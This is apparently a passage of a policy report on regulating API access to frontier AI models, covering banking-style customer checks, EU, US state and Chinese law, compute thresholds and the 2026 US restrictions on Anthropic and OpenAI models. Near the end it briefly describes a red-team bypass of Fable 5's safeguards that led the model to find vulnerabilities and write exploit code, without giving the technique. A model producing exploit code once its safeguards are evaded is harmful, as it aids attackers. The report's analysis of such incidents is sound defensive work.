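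The checks are also expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in the United States in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide. These figures show that banks now take the rules seriously, but neither they nor the rise in reports after 1985 show how much less money criminals launder as a result. Finance is good evidence that governments can make companies run customer checks, but weaker evidence that the checks prevent crime.

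Some of the banks' experience applies directly to API providers. An attacker can split a job among several API accounts, much as a launderer splits a deposit, and a banned company can return through a subsidiary. Banking rules also define ownership more strictly. Egan and Heim borrow a US Treasury definition that counts anyone who controls at least 25% of a company or has substantial control by other means. A check based on that definition would identify a 40% owner, whose stake is too small to trigger Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers.

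Supervision could be easier than in banking because a regulator would have far fewer companies to watch. Heim and colleagues make this point about cloud companies that can support frontier AI, and it also holds for the developers of leading closed models.

Other parts of the comparison with banks fail. A bank can count dollars, and Egan and Heim could count the computing in a training run, but no similar number measures the danger of a request. One short reply about a virus could be more dangerous than a million lines of ordinary code. A bank can sometimes freeze money before it leaves an account, but a provider can't take back an answer the user has already saved. A bank transfer also usually leaves a record at a second regulated bank, while an agent's output may go straight to a private laptop.

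Banking also differs in its international cooperation. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, sets common standards and names countries that fall short, and 166 national agencies share intelligence through a separate network. Ansari argues that the system has survived cross-border evasion only because of such institutions, which took decades to build. Heim and colleagues likewise say their scheme depends on adoption by many countries, since AI work could otherwise move to places with laxer oversight.

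Agents complicate even basic identity checks. US rules require a bank to form a "reasonable belief" that it knows each customer's true identity, which assumes the customer is a person or company with documents the bank can examine. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a public registry for agents that do business through a new kind of legal entity. An agent would present a digitally signed credential, and the other party would check it against the registry, probably in 100 to 300 milliseconds. This could establish who is responsible for an agent, but not what the agent will do.

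Banking also suggests a duty to report suspected wrongdoing without having to block it. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017) discusses a proposal by Gadinis and Mangels to place such a duty, modelled on money-laundering rules, on gatekeepers such as lawyers. This could help when an AI provider can't tell a paid penetration tester from a criminal, because the tester could keep working while the authorities investigated. The drawback is that if roughly half of the sessions still flagged after two rounds of screening are innocent, about half of the reports would give the government details of a law-abiding customer's work.

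Someone would have to enforce any of these duties, and Egan and Heim warn that cloud companies know much more about the technology than regulators do, so a regulator may not notice when a provider runs its checks badly. They recommend penalties large enough to hurt and rewards for employees who report violations, like those the United States already offers for reporting money laundering.

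## What do existing laws require of these providers?

Few laws require API providers to identify their customers the way banks must. The EU, China and three American states regulate companies that develop or offer capable models, but most of their rules require a company to study a model's risks, describe them and report serious accidents. If the programmer in the bug-fix example works in Berlin or San Francisco, neither the EU's AI Act nor California's frontier law requires OpenAI to verify the programmer's identity before Codex starts on the bug.

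### General-purpose models in the EU

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for models and for the systems people build around them. An agent is usually a system with a general-purpose model inside. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says the Act's definitions are broad enough to cover agents, although the Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary.

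The EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025. They apply to any company that puts such a model on the EU market, including by selling API access to European customers, wherever the company is based. Each provider must keep technical documentation for regulators, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

Providers must also give information to the firms that build on their models. HubSpot, for example, needs to know what the model behind its Breeze agents can and can't do, how to integrate it and which uses OpenAI forbids. If OpenAI withheld this, HubSpot could complain to the Commission. The Act doesn't require these firms to give providers information in return, so HubSpot doesn't have to tell OpenAI who its customers are.

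Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence escape the documentation duties, unless the model falls into the Act's highest category.

### Models with systemic risk

That category is for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning they could do serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes such a risk when a company has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks, though it may argue that its model is an exception.

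The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria in the Act's Annex XIII. One criterion covers the model's autonomy and the tools it can use, which the Commission says can be decisive. Another is reach, which the Act presumes to be high once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A company that offers its model through an API can count those users, but the developer of a downloadable model may not know how many businesses run it.

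Autonomy and tool use are awkward criteria for judging a model, because much of both comes from the agent framework it runs in. A regulator who tests the model in a poor framework could therefore miss abilities that would justify designation.

Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to do this. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the Act contains little about deliberate misuse, while the code requires extensive precautions against it. Every company that follows the code must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also test the model with tools and scaffolding, which partly solves the problem with Annex XIII.

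The code also gives limiting API access to vetted users at first as one example of a safety measure. Project Glasswing fits this example well. But a company can follow the code without vetting anyone if it can show that other measures make the risk acceptable.

It is unclear how much legal protection the code gives. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, states that codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity", but Gardhouse and colleagues write that compliance brings a presumption of conformity with the Act. Signing the code is still useful because companies can rely on an approved code to show how they comply.

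The EU's AI Office, part of the Commission, began supervising newer models in August 2026 and will start supervising models released before August 2, 2025 in August 2027, according to The Star's *EU transparency rules for general-purpose AI take effect* (2025). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual sales.

The Commission has also adopted detailed rules for inspecting models, in force since August 10, 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials demand access through an API, or to the weights and source code. They can also make the provider switch off logging that would reveal what the officials are testing. In urgent cases, they can keep a model off the market before formal proceedings open if they see a risk of serious damage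 and initial evidence of an infringement.

### What the customer does with it

One new EU rule does apply to the access layer. Since December 2, 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for this purpose, as well as any that foreseeably produce such material and lack adequate safeguards.

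The European Parliament and Council list safeguards that include filters, usage restrictions and ways to detect abuse. They add that a provider that keeps control of a system through a platform could follow up cases of misuse, within the limits of privacy law, but recognize that open-source releases call for different measures. This is close to the duty that supporters of access gating want for cyberattacks or biology, but it applies to a much narrower harm, which a classifier can often recognize from the output alone.

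The Act's heaviest duties on AI systems apply to those used for purposes it classes as high-risk, such as ranking job applicants or controlling critical infrastructure. The provider must manage risks, keep logs, design for human oversight and, before selling the system, show that it meets the requirements. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus delayed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now start on December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including recruitment, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

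Even then, an ordinary coding agent will probably not be classified as high-risk. In a table of common agents, Nannini and colleagues list the Act's transparency rules for coding agents, plus the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU product-security law, if the code goes into products. A recruitment agent could use the same model and make similar tool calls, but it is high-risk because the Act classifies agents by their purpose. That makes sense for protecting job applicants but does little to stop hackers, who won't declare a high-risk purpose.

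General-purpose agents are harder to classify. Draft Commission guidelines from May 2026 would treat them as high-risk unless the provider clearly excludes high-risk uses throughout its instructions, contracts and terms. Gardhouse and colleagues report that a disclaimer in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if the provider's other materials showed that such uses were feasible and foreseeable.

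The July amendments also introduced the term "Agentic AI" into the Act. The term appears in a list of technologies that independent assessors use to state what they are qualified to examine, and it creates no duty for anyone who offers an agent.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its requirements apply to "large" developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

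A large developer must publish a safety framework (a policy document, not an agent framework) and follow it. It must publish a report with each new frontier model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from its internal use of such models. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone's life is in imminent danger. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

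The law addresses catastrophic risk, which The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* summarizes as serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. Even if the law had been in force, the 2025 espionage campaign against about 30 organizations would probably not have met this high threshold for an incident report. Nobody reported deaths, injuries or losses on that scale, and people were still making the main decisions. California could therefore learn little from these reports about the kind of misuse that providers detect most often.

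Brookings observes that much of the law codifies what the major companies already claim to do. But a company that breaks a published promise can now face a penalty. The law does not require a company to promise that it will vet API customers before unlocking hacking abilities, but if its safety framework says it does, it has to do so.

New York passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in late 2025, effective January 1, 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. Illinois followed in mid-2026 with a law that also requires independent third-party audits, which no other US jurisdiction does, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center. The centre describes the three laws as an apparently coordinated set with shared definitions, and KPMG (2026) suggests that they could become a national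 standard in practice.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Because AI changes so fast that rules may be wrong if written early or useless if written late, the state has companies manage the risks and disclose evidence that officials can check. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also defends transparency as the right first step. Both arguments are reasonable for a state that doesn't yet know which controls work, but neither provides California with an immediate way to keep a dangerous customer off an API.

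The federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, so the states' rules may not be final. The federal government's own 2026 measure, Executive Order 14409, selects models by their cyber capabilities.

### China

China regulates access more directly. Its Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, bind companies that offer such services to the public in China, and expressly include those that do so through an API. The measures set no computing threshold. A provider that finds someone using its service for illegal activity must act, for example by issuing a warning, restricting features or ending the service, and must keep records and report the case to the authorities. A service that could sway public opinion also needs a security assessment, and its provider must register the algorithms.

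An older set of rules on synthetic content, in force since January 2023, also requires providers to verify users' real identities, for instance through a phone number or ID, before letting them publish. This requirement suits a chatbot that posts on social media better than an agent that fixes code in a private repository.

Both sets of rules apply according to the service a company offers, so they can cover an agent sold to the public even though neither defines an agent. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 encourages companies to adopt agents, with targets for adoption of agents and new smart devices to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. These targets are economic and add no new grounds for an API provider to refuse a customer.

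### Renting a computer from abroad

Two American proposals would regulate remote access to computing power. They are easy to mistake for rules on model APIs because the same cloud company may both rent out chips and sell access to Claude.

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies to identify their foreign customers. The companies would collect names, addresses, payment details and internet addresses, establish who owned corporate customers, and require their foreign resellers to do the same. They would also report foreigners who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The department took comments until April 2024 and had issued no final rule by the end of 2025. The reporting requirement lost its main legal basis in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the 2023 order on AI. That decision did not revoke the January 2021 order behind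 the identity checks.

The wording covers "infrastructure as a service", where a customer rents processing, storage or networks and can run software they choose. An ordinary model API doesn't fit this description, because the programmer can send any text to OpenAI, but OpenAI decides what software runs on its servers.

A hosted agent is harder to classify. Anthropic's Managed Agents can write a program and run it in a sandbox on Anthropic's computers, so a customer can in effect run almost any software there. A lawyer could argue that the sandbox is rented infrastructure with a model attached, or that the customer is buying a finished service and doesn't manage the machine. The rule's drafters were thinking of people who rent servers, and Commerce would need to settle the question if it ever finished the rule.

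US export controls can stop a company from shipping an advanced chip to China, but they generally don't stop a Chinese company from renting the same chip in Malaysia over the internet, unless the cloud provider knows the work is for certain military or weapons purposes. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department control a foreign person's remote access to an item under US export jurisdiction much as it controls the item's export. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate.

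Whether an API call counts as remote access to a chip depends on how literally one reads the bill. Every request makes a controlled chip do some work for the customer. But the customer can direct that work only by writing a prompt, and the bill's sponsors were mainly concerned with companies that train models on rented chips. Fine-tuning a model through an API is closer to that concern than asking it to fix a bug. The bill would give the department the power to regulate remote access and leave the details to later regulations, so passing it wouldn't by itself require OpenAI or Anthropic to check API customers.

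### Counting operations

The EU and the three states all use training computation to decide which models deserve attention. For a standard language model, there is a simple estimate:

*C* ≈ 6*ND*

Here *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of tokens in its training data. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the weights during training takes roughly four more.

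The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in 2024 that its V3 model used 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Those figures give about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is a third of the EU's threshold and about 3% of California's. The next table compares V3 with two hypothetical models. The lowest threshold, 10²³ operations, comes from Commission guidelines on which models normally count as general-purpose.

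| Training operations | General-purpose in the EU (10²³) | Presumed systemic risk in the EU (10²⁵) | Frontier model in California (10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 × 10²⁴ (DeepSeek V3) | Yes | No | No |
| 6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes | Yes |

When lawmakers set these computing thresholds, the few models that came near them were the most capable in the world. The link between computing and capability has since weakened. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote for Anthropic on December 4 that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations, many of them considerably less, and that these included some models that advanced the frontier. The totals include reinforcement learning as well as the first stage of training, according to the forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). The post calls the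 news very bad for international agreements based on monitoring computing.

A Claude model can be among the best in the world and still not be a "frontier model" under California's SB 53. The law would then not require Anthropic to publish a report on it, and an accident involving it might not count as a critical safety incident. Anthropic publishes long system cards anyway, but a company less interested in safety could choose not to.

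SB 53 probably still applies to Anthropic. A company counts as a frontier developer if even one of its models passes the threshold, and Kaplan wrote "most", not "all". In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov guesses that the Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, used more than 10²⁶ operations. The bigger gap is that a developer whose models all stay below the threshold could sell a very capable agent in California with no duties under SB 53.

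The EU's threshold works better for now, because a model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations is still presumed to carry systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a smaller one. But Anthropic has given no figures for individual models, so outsiders can't tell how many are close to 10²⁵. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report in a Chinese technology outlet, quotes Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, as writing that people often overestimate the computing behind the company's models, so a regulator who relied on such estimates would have had the wrong list of models.

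Any fixed threshold goes out of date as training methods improve. If the computing needed to reach the same ability fell to a third each year, companies could match a model exactly at the threshold with a ninth of the operations after two years. The count also leaves out gains made after training, an objection Ansari raises.

Thresholds have practical advantages. A company can calculate its total computation before it finishes training, and small firms can be sure they are exempt. Capability tests come later, cost more and have results that are easier to dispute. Computation works tolerably as a first filter if someone can add the models it misses. The Commission can add them, but California's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions, starting in January 2027, and the legislature would have to adopt them. Ziosi lists which companies to cover among the choices that will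 shape the law for years.

In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed pretraining loss as another measure. It measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, regardless of how much computing the training used. Kaplan welcomed the idea but pointed out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models skills such as writing code. A limit based on loss alone could therefore miss a large part of what makes a model good at running an agent.

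### One model, three companies

Laws that bind "the provider" become harder to apply when several companies share the work. Suppose a software firm, Beta, builds a recruitment agent on a model it accesses through the API of the model's developer, Alpha. A supermarket chain in France uses Beta's agent to rank job applicants, and the agent starts rejecting people over 50.

Under the AI Act, Alpha is the model provider, Beta is the system provider and the supermarket is the deployer. Alpha already has to tell Beta about the model's abilities and limits. From December 2027, Beta must manage the risk of discrimination, keep records and design the agent so that people can oversee it. The supermarket must assign competent staff to that oversight, follow Beta's instructions and tell applicants that it is using the system. Alpha and Beta must also agree in writing on the information and technical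 access that Beta needs to comply.

This gives each company a task it can do, but perhaps none of them has enough information to explain the rejections. Alpha may not know that anyone is ranking applicants, and it has no duty to find out. Beta can't inspect the model's weights, and the supermarket sees only a ranked list. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that a model provider can't fully anticipate risks that appear only in a particular framework with particular tools, so someone has to keep managing them once the agent is in use.

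Now suppose Beta had sold a general office assistant, and the supermarket decided on its own to use it to rank applicants. This change of purpose would make the supermarket the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties. Beta would have to help by supplying documentation, information about known failures and access for testing. The European Parliament and Council added fines for companies that ignore these duties to help. Beta would owe no such help if it had clearly specified that customers mustn't turn the assistant into a high-risk system. This exception could leave the hardest work to the supermarket, which is poorly placed to test an AI system.

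If Beta had used an open-source framework from a fourth company, that company would not need a written agreement with Beta, because the Act exempts free and open-source tools. The exemption doesn't cover general-purpose models. Beta could become a model provider by training Alpha's model further. Commission guidelines suggest a threshold for this further training of roughly one third of the computing used to train the original model, which few customers would approach.

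The AI Office oversees Alpha's model, while a national authority in France would normally supervise Beta's agent. If Alpha had built both, the AI Office would supervise both, with exceptions for areas such as regulated products and critical infrastructure. Claude Code would therefore usually have one supervisor in the EU, and an agent that another company built on Claude would have at least two.

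The American state laws place all the duties on Alpha, if it is large enough, and none on Beta or the supermarket. This is simpler than dividing the duties, but Alpha can report only what it learns. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, for example, California's reporting duty stays with Anthropic, although AWS is in a better position to notice an incident.

If someone used the same chain for a cyberattack, the EU's system rules would add little, because an office assistant misused for hacking isn't in a high-risk category. Alpha would have the main duty, under the systemic-risk rules, but only if its model qualifies. The AI Act doesn't require Beta to ask for the attacker's name, even though Beta may be the only company that knows it.

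| Regime | Who is bound | Trigger | Main duties | Duty to identify API customers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: general-purpose models | Model providers | Putting the model on the EU market | Documentation, information for firms that build on it | No | In force since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 |
| EU: systemic risk | Model providers | Over 10²⁵ operations, or designation | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | No, but the code suggests vetting as one option | As above |
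| EU: high-risk systems | Mainly system providers; also deployers | Purpose, such as recruitment | Risk management, logs, human oversight | No | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Over 10²⁶ operations; most duties need revenue over $500 million | Published safety framework, model reports, incident reports | No | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Similar to California | Similar, with a 72-hour incident deadline | No | From January 2027 |
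| Illinois frontier law | Large frontier developers | Similar to California | Similar, plus independent audits | No | Enacted mid-2026 |
| China: Interim Measures and synthetic-content rules | Service providers, including through an API | Offering the service to the public in China | Acting on illegal use, reporting it, security assessment for some | Yes, for publishing services | In force since 2023 |
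| US cloud customer rule | Cloud companies and their foreign resellers | Foreign customer renting infrastructure | Identity checks | Not for an ordinary API; unclear for hosted agents | Proposed January 2024; no final rule by the end of 2025 |
| Remote Access Security Act | Companies giving foreign persons remote access | Access to an export-controlled item | Whatever licensing rules Commerce writes | Not by itself | Passed the House in January 2026 |

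## How did the US government restrict access to frontier models in 2026?

None of the American laws in that table lets a federal agency decide who may use a particular AI model, but in June 2026 federal officials restricted access to the newest models from two companies. The Commerce Department used export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Two weeks later, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to customers the government had approved. Earlier that month, President Trump had signed an order stating that it did not authorize mandatory licensing of AI models.

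### The order of June 2

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, says in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that Executive Order 14409 was a response to the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April. Section 3 of the order (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026) gave a group of agencies 60 days to complete two tasks.

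One job was to develop a classified test of models' advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The other job was to work with AI developers to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer could ask whether a model in development was covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who would get access next.

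The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, not to the public. If a developer gave the government a model on September 1, partners might receive it on October 1 and the public much later. Anthropic's partners had Mythos Preview for about two months before the public got a model of that class.

Selecting models by what they can do covers efficiently trained models that a threshold on training operations would miss. But a developer can't run a classified test itself, so it has to ask the government whether its model qualifies.

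The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security, a law and policy site, points out that Trump could not lawfully have created one by executive order alone. He would have needed an existing statute, which the order doesn't invoke, or a new one from Congress.

The disclaimer also applies only to the order's section on frontier models, and a later clause preserves agencies' powers under other laws. The Commerce Department could therefore use export controls ten days later without formally breaching the order, although the Center for American Progress considers the two actions contradictory.

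Other parts of the order were meant to widen access. Trump told the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. He told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies could coordinate finding and fixing software flaws, and told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

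The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies three ways the voluntary review could fail: major developers could decline to take part, the criteria could cover too few models, or the review could be too short to find the risks. Funding was also uncertain, since the order relies on existing budgets and the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse for the coming fiscal year.

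### Why a rule about foreigners cut off everyone

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, it received a directive to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The law firm HSF Kramer writes that the Commerce Department gave the company 90 minutes to comply.

The restrictions did not bar American customers from using the two models, but Anthropic disabled both for all customers because it could not reliably check nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available.

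If the programmer in the bug-fix example had been using Fable 5 in Chicago that evening, Anthropic's server could have matched the credential to an account, and the IP address would have suggested an American location. Neither would have shown whether the programmer was a US citizen or a Canadian on a work visa, and the IP address would have made an American on holiday in Toronto look foreign.

Business accounts were even harder to check, since one account can serve hundreds of employees or thousands of the company's customers. Anthropic could not collect proof of citizenship from all of them in an evening. If it guessed wrong about anyone, it would violate the directive, so switching off both models was the only way to be sure of complying.

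The shutdown therefore also ended access to Mythos 5 for the American members of Project Glasswing. Anthropic later changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect information about citizenship and nationality, which HSF Kramer presumes was an attempt to comply. Another law firm's guide, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need similar controls.

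### The argument over the bypass

The government did not publish the directive or its reasons. Most of what the public knows comes from Anthropic, which had a strong commercial interest in restoring access to its models.

According to Anthropic, officials acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers. The researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards and led it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

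Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, disputes that this justified a recall. The company had received only verbal evidence from the government, and the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration of the technique, which found a few minor, already known flaws. The company argued that recalling models over bypasses this narrow would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

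Anthropic later tested other models on the vulnerabilities described in the Amazon report. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could all identify them. Every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models.

Anthropic says it sets Fable 5's classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones. It considers a bypass minor if it only reaches requests in that margin, more serious if it unlocks a specific harmful task, and most serious if it is a universal jailbreak. Anthropic rated the Amazon technique minor, which would explain why a bypass of strong safeguards produced results available from weaker models.

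Comparing Fable 5 with other models is the right way to judge how much the bypass helped an attacker. If a foreign hacker could get the same result from a Chinese model, barring them from Fable 5 would have prevented little. But Anthropic's tests covered what the Amazon researchers had extracted, and a more determined attacker might have got further with the same technique. Officials may have worried about this, but outsiders can't tell without knowing their reasons.

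Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models, examined the safeguards Fable 5 had before and after the incident. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the department's own experts thought highly of the safeguards whose failure had apparently prompted its directive.

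The bypass also doesn't explain why the directive covered Mythos 5. Anthropic had already lifted that model's cybersecurity classifiers for vetted users, so those users had no need to bypass them.

### Eighteen days

Anthropic spent the next two weeks reviewing the report with the government, Amazon and others. It trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and passes the request to Opus 4.8. The classifier also made Fable 5 flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging than it had before the controls.

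On June 26, the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still working with officials to restore access for the other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones.

Anthropic also made commitments beyond fixing the classifier. It would give the government earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff on hand during testing. It would report serious bypasses quickly, share its findings on attackers before publishing them, and set aside computing power for government tests. Anthropic did not say which of these steps, if any, had persuaded the Commerce Department to lift the controls.

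With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for the severity of a bypass. The draft has four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the bypass takes someone beyond what other tools already offer.
- **Breadth:** how many different offensive tasks it works for.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how much skill and effort an attacker needs to turn it into an attack.
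- **Discoverability:** how easily someone can find or obtain the technique.

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on capability gain, because weaker models produced the same results. With a shared scale, the government could still have disagreed with that score, but both sides would have known which fact they were disputing. Anthropic wanted to go further, with rules for all frontier developers written into law. It had said in its June 12 statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set by statute.

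### Twenty customers for GPT-5.6

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on June 26, the day Anthropic got its partial approval, after showing the model to officials over the previous month. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, OpenAI knew it might have to stagger the release but did not expect the government to approve customers one by one or to limit the launch to about 20 companies.

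*OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI shared customers' names with the government as part of the approval process, and the government gave feedback. The approved organizations could use the model through the API and Codex, while ChatGPT subscribers had to wait.

OpenAI could enforce this list much more easily than Anthropic could have enforced a rule about nationality. OpenAI had to turn on the model only for the approved organizations' accounts, without finding out which of their employees were foreign.

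The government was worried about cybersecurity. OpenAI called Sol, the strongest of the three versions, its most capable model yet for cybersecurity. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it didn't produce a complete working exploit on its own. OpenAI concluded that the model was better at helping people find and fix flaws than at carrying out whole attacks.

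The limit also covered the two cheaper versions, Terra and Luna, even though OpenAI described Terra as competitive with GPT-5.5, which the public could already use. Terra may have been included for its cyber ability, since all three versions did better on a hacking benchmark when they had more time to reason.

OpenAI went along with the process but objected to it in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). The company did not want government control of access to become the "long-term default", because this would keep the best tools from users, developers, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It called the preview a short-term step and the strongest path to a broad release within weeks.

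CAISI then tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On July 7, a source told Axios that the administration had approved the release, and OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 would be available to everyone on July 9. A White House official denied that there was any approval. Axios' *Scoop* quotes the official as saying, "No such permission is required or granted", and that the companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

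The Center for American Progress treats the green light as the moment when government approval became formal practice, but doesn't mention the denial. As the official said, no law required OpenAI to wait. But two weeks before the preview, the Commerce Department had forced OpenAI's main competitor to take its best models off the market, which gave OpenAI a good reason to accept a request it disliked. OpenAI might have agreed anyway, since it was also helping the administration design the review framework.

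| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the restriction | Export-control directive | Request to the company |
| Who was supposed to have access | Anyone except foreign nationals | About 20 approved organizations |
| Who did have access at first | Nobody | The approved organizations, through the API and Codex |
| Start | June 12, three days after release | June 26, at release |
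| End | Controls lifted June 30, Fable 5 back July 1 | General release July 9 |

### Is an API call an export?

Since the government did not publish the directive, outsiders have had to infer its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. The Commerce Department uses this law to control "dual-use" goods and technology, which have both civilian and military uses.

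The law lets the department privately notify a company that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. Lawyers call this notice an "is informed" letter. The department doesn't have to publish the letter or consult anyone first, so it can act within hours. It has often used such letters to stop shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. The chipmaker Nvidia received one in 2025.

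According to Just Security, the government had used such letters before, but never one this broad. The directive covered every foreign national in the world and applied to models that had not previously been under any export controls. HSF Kramer calls it the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models. In May 2025, the same department had announced that it would rescind the Biden administration's "AI diffusion" export rule, saying the rule would have stifled American innovation.

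When someone in France uses Fable 5 through the API, the weights stay on the provider's computers and only text travels to France, so it is not obvious that Anthropic was exporting anything.

The Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access, supports the view that ordinary API use is not an export. If using a computer remotely already counted as an export, the Commerce Department would have much less need for the bill. This evidence is imperfect, since the bill is aimed mainly at rented chips and Congress sometimes passes a law just to remove doubt.

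A government lawyer could reply that the text the model produces is itself an export. US rules restrict exports of some technical information as well as physical goods, and they treat releasing that information to a foreign national inside the country as a "deemed export". The rules could therefore apply if Fable 5 gave a foreign user controlled technical information. But this argument depends on what the text contains, and it would be hard to apply to someone who asks the model to edit a letter.

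The deemed-export argument is stronger for Anthropic's foreign employees. Some of them may be able to see the model's weights or training code, and that access looks much more like a transfer of technology than an API reply does.

The department could also avoid the question of exports by treating the running of the service as an activity that needs a licence. According to Just Security, the power behind "is informed" letters covers activities as well as shipments. Officials would then have to find that the service may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. That finding seems hard to support unless the government had other evidence, because the reported bypass concerned flaws in software.

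Based on public information, the directive's legal basis looks weak when applied to ordinary customers and stronger when applied to employees with access to the weights. For about a month, a court could have settled the question.

### The Legion lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, had built its legal software on Fable 5. On June 23, eleven days after the directive, it sued the federal government in Washington. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion asked the judge to vacate the order and planned to seek an injunction against its enforcement. The company described the harm to its business as "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

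Legion argued in its complaint that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It also relied on its contractual right to use Fable 5. The case could therefore have allowed a customer, rather than the model's developer, to test in court whether the department may control access to a model in this way.

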